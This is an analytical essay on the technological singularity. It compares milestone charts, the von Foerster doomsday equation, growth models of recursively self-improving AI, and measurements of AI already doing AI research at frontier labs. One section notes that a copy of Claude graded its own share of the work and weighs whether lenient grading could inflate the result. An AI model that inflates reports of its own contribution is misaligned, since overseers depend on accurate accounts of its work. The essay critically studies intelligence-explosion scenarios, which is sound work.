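| First | 2009 | 2033 |
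| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential column, each wait between milestones is less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit in by about 2022. The curve is exponential only when plotted against the milestone's number; it is hyperbolic against calendar time, which is why it reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's own curves stay finite, and he derived his date of 2045 from computing power, so the dates in that column are Modis's reading of the chart, not Kurzweil's forecast.

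Modis's position also shifted. In the 2006 review he estimated the ceiling from the supposed "knee" of the curve, and concluded that milestones would be arriving every six months by about 2020 before they began to slow down. He thought this agreed well with his S-curve, considering how crude both methods were. But on the S-curve, the first of these milestones would still not have arrived by 2020.

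### Whether AI counts as a milestone

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reported that none of the five milestones had appeared. He found many small advances but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". The text grew out of a talk he gave in September 2021 and was first published in a journal in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. He did name AI as part of a possible cluster for 2033, along with robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars.

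Modis has since changed his mind. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. He dropped the cosmic events, kept 14 human milestones beginning with the domestication of fire, and moved his forecast for the next one to 2050–2052.

AI in 2023 came fourteen years later than the exponential fit predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. The exponential fit fails because it predicted five milestones and only one occurred. The S-curve also has a problem, because its peak has moved. In 2002 Modis placed the peak of change at the internet and concluded that "we are sitting on top of the world". The new peak falls close to AI, and he says the old conclusion "seems now to be reinforced". If the peak moves forward whenever a new milestone arrives, it is hard to tell whether the rate of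 change has peaked or is still rising.

Nobody has a rule for what belongs on the list. Modis tried to reduce the subjectivity by emailing more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the few scientists he credits with contributions saw his list first and suggested only one or two additions each. ChatGPT produced one of the four main lists he used in 2025, which he then checked and edited. The dates also changed between the two versions. The domestication of fire moved from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* from 555,000 to about 267,000, which reversed their order. Someone who wanted to defend the exponential trend could add the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines to AI and come close to five. Whether the count is none, one or nearly five depends on a judgement about importance, which Modis's arithmetic can't settle.

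### Why recent events seem to crowd together

Modis himself raised the most damaging objection to the chart, in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. Would Thomas Edison have thought so, he wondered, and would anyone remember Facebook in a thousand years? People know more about recent events than distant ones, and fewer events stand out the further back they look. That alone, he wrote, "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". (In the 2025 list, social media shares the newest milestone with AI and big data.)

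The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had raised the same objection to a timeline of his own. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he counted back from 2040 in doubling intervals, using an 80-year human lifetime as the unit. Modern humans begin to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64, the first commercial computers at one, and personal computers and the web at half a lifetime, in 2000. He allowed an error of about 10% on each date.

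He then told readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963, wanted to witness the convergence and could not expect to live long past 2040, so he might have picked patterns that suited him. He suggested that a historian in 1525 could have done the same. Western printing arrived around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would converge in 1540.

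The 10% margin is wider than it looks. Moving the point of convergence from 2040 back to 2006, when he was writing, shortens every interval by 34 years, which is within 10% of any interval longer than 340 years. Entries before about 1700 therefore fit either date. The predicted date depends on the last few entries, which are the most influenced by his sense of what matters, although the 40,000 years of history make the pattern look impressive.

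Schmidhuber's explanation was that both individual memory and history books may give equal space to successively longer stretches of the past. Suppose two list-makers, one writing in 1500 and the other in 2000, each remember two events for every tenfold step back in time.

| Years before the writer's present | Wait until the next event (years) | Date for the writer in 1500 | Date for the writer in 2000 |
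| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 6,838 | about 8500 BC | about 8000 BC |
| 3,162 | 2,162 | about 1660 BC | about 1160 BC |
| 1,000 | 684 | 500 | 1000 |
| 316 | 216 | 1184 | 1684 |
| 100 | 68 | 1400 | 1900 |
| 32 | 22 | 1468 | 1968 |
| 10 | not yet known | 1490 | 1990 |

Each wait is a bit under a third of the previous one. By Modis's measure, change more than triples with every milestone, which is a perfect exponential. If the writers continue the series, the writer in 1500 finds infinitely many milestones arriving by 1500, and the writer in 2000 finds them arriving by 2000. Both would conclude that history is about to end, but neither list contains any information about whether important events were becoming more frequent. They could have been happening at a constant rate throughout.

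In the 2025 paper, Modis tries to answer his own objection by arguing that a handful of supremely important milestones should survive the passage of time, that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, and that people recognised the internet and AI as important at once. I expect the survival argument to hold for fire and writing, but it is much less convincing for the recent milestones that determine his forecasts, because they have had no time to be forgotten. Instant recognition is partly built into his dates, since he dates each milestone to when society began to feel its impact.

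The milestone chart is not independent evidence of acceleration, since it would look much the same whether or not the acceleration were real. This objection does not prove that the acceleration is an illusion, because Schmidhuber's historian is invented and a proper test would need lists that people wrote in earlier centuries.

### Adams and the square root of history

The natural remedy is to use a quantity that people can count. Fisher and Severini recount that Henry Adams did this in 1904, when he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the growth of coal output, which had been doubling roughly every ten years. At that rate, output would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

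Adams later extended the law to thought, and expected the curve to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In a 1909 essay, he supposed that the mechanical age lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and that each new age lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. An electrical age would then last about seventeen years and the next age about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. Extending the mechanical age by a century moves the limit to about 2025.

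The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so by the same rule the electrical age should have lasted five years instead of seventeen. Adams's method therefore gives a different date in months than in years, and even in years it gives 1921 or 2025 depending on one assumption. It has not predicted anything, even though 2025 is close to the date at which several technology executives now say the singularity began.

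### The doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot did far better with world population. In November 1960 they published a paper in Science titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, after the date on which the number of people would go to infinity.

They began with a reason for growth to speed up. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but people can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at overcoming hazards, and grow faster as a result. If N is the population, the growth rate per person rises with N, and

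dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

for constants a₀ and k. They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is almost 1, so the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for a formula with three fitted numbers covering two thousand years. The fitted date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

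Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that the date was secure because they had to extend their data by only 4%. They wrote that Charlemagne could have worked it out to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. But the 4% refers to time, and over that time they were extrapolating the population from three billion to infinity. The formula also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

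The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the real population was above the curve. The mathematician James Serrin asked in Science in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Stuart Umpleby reported there in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that the population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the date.

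By then, population growth had long since stopped accelerating as the formula assumes. The formula requires the annual growth rate to keep rising, to 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Real growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined. It fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was so far above the curve that it took about another twenty years to drop below it. Someone who checked only the total population would have thought the forecast was on track for two decades after the acceleration had ended. Other forecasts defended on the grounds that the curve has fitted so far could be wrong for the same reason.

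The narrow margin of error was also misleading. It covered scatter around the chosen formula but not the possibility that the formula was wrong. Even with that formula, the date could vary more than the margin implies. *End of the world in 2026?* includes an interactive version in which a doomsday around 2100, with a somewhat larger exponent, also fits reasonably well.

Birth rates fell while people were becoming richer and living longer, so a shortage of resources doesn't seem to have stopped the growth. That page nevertheless attributes the failure to the missing limit on resources, which is the usual case for an S-curve. Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Modis, who was right that growth would bend, says much the same, that higher living standards gave people things they would rather do.

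The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite, so it would be unfair to treat the paper as a simple blunder. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He never publicly admitted how much of the paper was showmanship. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), who went through his archive, reads it in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* as an argument that humanity should regulate its own numbers by lowering the birth rate. The paper proposed a "people-stat" that would keep the average family at a little above two children. The world average is now about 2.3 without such a device.

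The equation was therefore reasonable as a warning, and its condition stopped holding. However, it can't justify going from "this has been true for two thousand years" to predicting a date. The same criticism applies to Adams and the milestone charts, but not to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which starts from what a machine could do and uses no historical series.

It also leaves open whether the feedback could return in another form. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the old loop as one in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. He argues that slowing population growth broke the loop in the 1960s, and that AI might restore it by turning money directly into researchers. A month before von Foerster's doomsday, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted that the population was still finite and that hyperbolic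 growth was back "as a hypothesis about software". Because the new researchers in that version are programs, it no longer matters much how many children people want.

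## Mathematical models of self-improving machines

Good argued that if machines can design machines, every improvement in them also improves the designers, which gives a reason for progress to speed up. This argument for an intelligence explosion does not rely on extrapolating past trends, and it is the best one the singularity's supporters have. It now has practical importance because AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones.

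### Good's and Chalmers's premises

Good's 1965 argument comes to five steps:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, so the process would repeat.
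5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It is also the weakest step, because each machine may improve on its designer by a smaller margin than the last. If the first machine gains 10 points over people, the second gains 5 more, and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

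Chalmers tried to close this gap in his 2010 paper. He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
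4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Every premise has the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of interest in building such machines. For the second premise, Chalmers assumes that people will create AI by a method they can keep improving. The third depends on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as capable as the original.

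His evidence for the thesis is fairly slight. He points out that only a modest gap in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. Thorstad thinks, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that a claim this strong needs much better evidence. The Turing comparison covers one step near the human level, but the argument works only if the returns hold up over dozens of steps.

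### Growth at the rate kA^r

To find out how fast such a loop would run, researchers usually let A stand for the capability of AI and make its rate of improvement depend on A itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly capability feeds back into improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of successive doublings, in months, when the first takes a year.

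| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Tenth | 272 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Total for ten | 898 | 120 | 40 |
| Total for infinitely many | infinite | infinite | 41 |

At r = 1 growth is exponential. Below 1 it continues forever but keeps slowing in percentage terms, so ten doublings take 75 years at r = 0.5. Above 1 it is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at the time

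t* = 1 / ((r − 1) × k × A₀^(r − 1))

where A₀ is the starting value. Von Foerster's population equation is nearly the same formula with r = 2.

Economists have often avoided values of r above 1. Sandberg describes two growth theorists who ruled them out because they imply infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. The theorists ruled out values below 1 by a similar argument about the distant past, which left only exponential growth, where r equals 1. Sandberg objects that a model can be useful without holding forever. The practical question is whether r stays above 1 long enough to make a difference.

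### What determines r

The usual starting point is an equation the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

E is the amount of research labour and δ is a productivity constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce results only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

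With human researchers, E grows slowly and a positive β eventually wears progress down. But suppose AI does all the research. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives growth at the rate kA^r with

r = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of A multiplies the research output by 2^λ and the difficulty by 2^β, so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β.

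Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as a lower bound, since a real system could also improve its intelligence.

### An estimate of seventeen months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put numbers into this model. The authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They took their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who had compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in each. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39. (Chan and colleagues define r as λ divided by β. That also gives 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. On both definitions r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.)

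Improvements in software currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With these values, each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. Li and colleagues calculate that the formula reaches infinity about two months later, at 19 months. Chan and colleagues regard the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

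The starting workforce would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. It divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI alone can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that AI models have used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. It also assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models.

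The estimate of r is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Ho and Whitfill's central values for λ/β run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some gains they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimate too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those could raise r.

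The value of λ is also odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply output by 2.6, although Ord and most economists assume that crowding keeps λ at 1 or below. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β would give an r of 0.99, just under the threshold. But Ho and Whitfill estimated the two together, so a lower λ would probably come with a lower β. Setting λ to 1 and keeping their ratio fixed makes r about 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion therefore still holds if β is lowered along with λ, but not if λ alone is lowered to 1.

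Li and colleagues calculated how this uncertainty affects the time to the singularity. Under one assumed distribution for r, chosen to match the published intervals, r has a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the median time to the singularity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. The average time is infinite because r might be only barely above 1. These numbers, which they offer as illustrations rather than forecasts, are a good reason not to use the model to predict a single date.

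### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation with kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If A instead grows at the rate A × log(A), its growth is double exponential, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil claims to see double exponential growth in computing, and he thought it more plausible than a curve that reaches infinity.

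A bigger problem is that the equation treats feedback as instant. A company has to train a new model before that model can help design its successor, and Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time". If the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by then, however large the improvements are.

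A true singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs design the chips they run on. They double the chips' speed in two years, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Even small improvements would be enough if the cycles shortened like this, provided that A kept growing without limit. Real cycles have practical limits, since designing better training takes months and building a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades.

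Li and colleagues proved a similar result in October 2026 for the equations that Chan and colleagues use. They assumed that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay, and found that any delay, however short, prevents A from reaching infinity at a finite date. Growth could still be very fast. With a three-month delay, about the length of a long training run, the logarithm of A would eventually double every 6.4 months. A system that had improved 100-fold would have improved 10,000-fold about six months later and 100-million-fold six months after that.

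The result rules out only infinite growth, which few people expected anyway. Ord thinks that in an explosion, growth would most likely start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the cycles, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off in an S-curve. He adds that progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human research every year.

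### Why measuring the present doesn't settle it

Ord points out that growth rates rising by equal steps, such as monthly growth in some measure of AI going from 10% to 20% to 30%, can look hyperbolic but never lead to a singularity. Whether the measure reaches infinity depends on how fast it grows at every level it will pass through, including levels that nobody has observed. A singularity could therefore follow a period of slow growth, or fail to follow a period of fast growth.

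Even in the simple kA^r model, early data are hard to interpret. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the first three take 34 months at r = 1.1 and 39 months at r = 0.9, but A becomes infinite in finite time only in the first case. Li and colleagues considered an ideal observer who sees every improvement and has to choose between steady growth and one specific form of acceleration. At r = 1.39, if each improvement doubles A, the observer needs eight or nine improvements to be 95% reliable, according to their formula. By then, only about a tenth of the expected time to the singularity is left.

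There is also no agreed unit for A. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's argument that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in fields such as chess. It gives his opponents little support, because their choice of a scale on which progress looks explosive is no better justified than his.

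### Complexity and harder ideas

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that building a machine with human-level intelligence would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works, and that progress towards that understanding slows as it advances, because each discovery about a complicated system reveals more to explain and requires more specialised theories. They called this the "complexity brake".

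Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because it has to fit in the human genome. He estimated the brain's share of the genome at about 25 million bytes after compression, with repeated patterns producing much of the brain's structure. This answered only part of the objection, because a short design can still be very hard to understand.

The complexity brake has mattered less than Allen and Greaves expected, because companies built today's most capable systems without first understanding how human thought works. AI research may still get harder as it advances, but that depends on the size of β, which needs to be measured.

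The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom and three co-authors. They found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research productivity across the US economy had been halving about every 13 years. Thorstad uses findings like these to argue that a self-improving machine would run into diminishing returns.

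The Moore's law figure supports the other side. If growth stays constant while research effort rises, λ/β equals the number of doublings in output for each doubling in effort. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. The ratio is roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Growth in transistor counts didn't explode, because people were doing most of the research and doubling the number of transistors didn't double the number of people.

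Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as labour, so the ratio for labour alone would be lower than that figure. For the economy as a whole, the same calculation gives a ratio well below 1. Falling research productivity therefore rules out an explosion in some fields but not in others. Ho and Whitfill's estimates put AI software between the two, close enough to the threshold that neither side should be confident.

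### Computing power and time as bottlenecks

Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the rest becomes. In AI research, the obvious likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. A million artificial researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In their basic model, the elasticity was above 1, meaning the two were good substitutes and extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two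 were complements, and a fixed supply of chips would prevent a software explosion. Whether experiments do have to grow in this way is not yet settled.

Small experiments can sometimes predict what will work at large scale, as Chan and colleagues point out, and better research might make such predictions more reliable. But more efficient algorithms don't automatically solve the problem. If they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training by the same factor, companies can train larger models and will need larger experiments to match.

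Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times the gain in staff productivity it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough, and thinks that a 40-fold speed-up would do much more than double the pace.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) reports simulations in which even a searcher that always chose the best available experiment took almost 100 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. Much AI research happens inside computers, where tests can be quick, so this delay counts more against sudden leaps in medicine or manufacturing than against a software explosion.

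### How much AI research AI already does

These disputes used to be hypothetical, but companies and outside researchers now publish measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy that Epoch AI proposed. By August, Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

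IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it AI had done. It is not ideal for Claude to grade its own contribution, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be explained by lenient grading, unless the grading also changed.

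The share of tasks that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If all the tasks took equal time and AI did its 26% instantly, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, leaving aside any help that people got with the rest. The figure OpenAI reported for mid-August, 3.1 days of work by coding agents for every human working day, has the same limitation. Li and colleagues describe it as a measure of activity from which one can't infer λ, β or r.

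Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured something closer to the quantities in the equations. They tested how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. In each of eight research tasks, a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. They gave 24 human experts the same agent and budget of 40 hours on one processor, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

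The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach the same score. It was 2.3 times as efficient, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. This matters for the compute bottleneck because halving the number of experiments a researcher needs has in effect the same result as doubling their chips.

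The final scores have grown less dramatically, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore been reaching good results much faster, without a matching improvement in quality. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for ideas with a component that was new to the literature and found none, but the experts' submissions contained none either. The tasks are also tidier than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

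The most direct estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR reportedly attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If this is right, Anthropic probably overestimated how much productivity would have to rise to double the pace of progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

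### How far the argument still depends on extrapolation

Good's argument gives a mechanism, so critics have to show why it would fail, whether because of diminishing returns, scarce computing power or work that AI can't do. It isn't enough to point out that exponentials always end. The claim that AI can substantially speed up AI research no longer needs much extrapolation, since METR's estimate suggests that AI already has.

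Getting from there to a tenfold speed-up does require extrapolation. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the software has to become about 360 times better while r stays at 1.39. That is a short extrapolation by Kurzweil's standards, because at today's pace software would improve that much in a little over three years. The extrapolation in labour is larger, because the effective research workforce also grows 360-fold, and economists have tested such equations mainly where growth was a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether λ would stay the same with so many researchers working at once.

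The calculation also starts from full automation, and 26% is far from that. The remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case the recent rise is a poor guide to when AI will lead all of them. The number of researchers may also be a poor guide to progress, because many mediocre researchers might never have the idea that a single brilliant one would.

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive go furthest beyond the evidence. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also call this a naive extrapolation, and the trend behind it is less than a year old. Even von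 Foerster's growth law, which was based on two thousand years of data and a plausible feedback loop, stopped holding within about fifteen years.

The loop in AI research is at least easier to check than his was. Estimating r properly would require figures on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord would also like companies to report their generation times. Most of these data exist only inside the companies, which have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

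## What economic growth data show

National accounts, the official statistics on what a country produces, earns and invests, are public, unlike the AI companies' internal figures. If machines could do most of the work people do, output per hour should rise faster and faster, and the owners of the machines should collect a growing share of income. Economists have looked for signs that this has begun.

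The accounts also reflect how much people will pay for extra computing, which Kurzweil's chart of computing power leaves out. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) writes that the economy "does not run on bits alone". People may love their phones, but they still need food. If computing takes up a thousandth of everyone's spending, a millionfold improvement in it raises total output by far less than a millionfold.

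The US economy normally grows by 2% or 3% a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, researchers who write about "explosive" growth usually mean that the world economy grows by about 30% a year, which would double it every two to three years. Nordhaus uses a lower threshold and counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

### Fast computers and slow mail

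The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) began *Singularity draft review* by noting that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for the steamship, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. Quiggin thought that people who work with computers assumed everyone else had lived through the same unprecedented progress they had. Outside computing, he argued, progress had become very slow, and the average American spent more time in the car getting to work and the shops than a generation earlier.

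Quiggin's reissued review, *Singularity review repost* (2012), adds haircuts and restaurant meals, which take as much labour as they did a century ago. The economist William Baumol had pointed out in the 1960s that services like these, which machines have barely changed, therefore employ a growing proportion of workers as machines take over the work in other industries.

Quiggin saw two possible futures for computing. In one, computers go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, so further improvements hardly matter to the economy. In the other, digital technology keeps taking over new activities, each of which then starts to improve as fast as computing. He noted that productivity in communications had grown by 4% or 5% a year for decades, then by about 70% a year once the signals became digital.

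The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a household spends $5 of its fixed $100 budget on computing. The price of computing then halves every two years for twenty years, falling to 1/1,024 of its original level.

| Elasticity of demand | Amount of computing bought | Spending on computing | Yearly gain in purchasing power after twenty years |
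| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 256 times as much | $1.25 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | $5 | 1.7% |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times as much | $20 | 7% |

The last column is roughly the share of the budget spent on computing multiplied by the rate at which the price of computing is falling. With an elasticity of 0.8, the household has 256 times as much computing as before, but it hardly benefits from further progress because it spends so little on computing. With an elasticity of 1.2, the same technical progress makes the household 7% better off every year.

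Quiggin called this a "knife-edge", because steady growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. He suggested that it might, because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power. He guessed that the elasticity was slightly above 1. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he would not rule out a period of extremely fast growth.

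Nordhaus looked for the same effect in US spending on 89 kinds of goods and services between 1929 and 2012. Products whose relative prices fell tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below 1. Telecommunications, internet services and similar products gained share, but the overall shift in spending slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a small effect that works against acceleration.

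Even very elastic demand couldn't by itself produce a singularity in Nordhaus's sense, because an economy can't grow faster than its fastest-growing sector. Growth without limit has to come from the way goods are produced.

### Growth from labour and information capital

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is labour, L, which stays constant or grows slowly. The other is information capital, K, which covers computers, software and the machines they run. Each unit of capital becomes more productive over time, and A stands for how productive it is. (This A rises at a fixed rate, unlike the A in the equations for self-improving machines.) Output is

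Y = [a × (A × K)^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a sets capital's initial share of income. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If effective capital, A × K, doubles while labour stays the same, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes by a factor of 2^ρ. At σ = 1.25 it rises by 15%, at σ = 1 it doesn't change, and at σ = 0.8 it falls by 16%.

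Capital's share of income, which economists write as θ (theta), determines how fast the economy grows:

growth of Y = θ × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − θ) × growth of L

When σ is above 1, effective capital grows faster than labour and θ rises towards 100%. The same rate of invention then adds more to output each year, because it improves an input that contributes a growing share of output. Faster growth also leaves more output to invest in new capital, so K grows faster. Growth therefore accelerates even though the rate of invention stays the same.

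In Nordhaus's illustration, labour is constant, A rises by 10% a year and σ is 1.25, so ρ is 0.2. With a starting capital share of 30%, the formula becomes

Y = [0.3 × (A × K)^0.2 + 0.7 × L^0.2]^5

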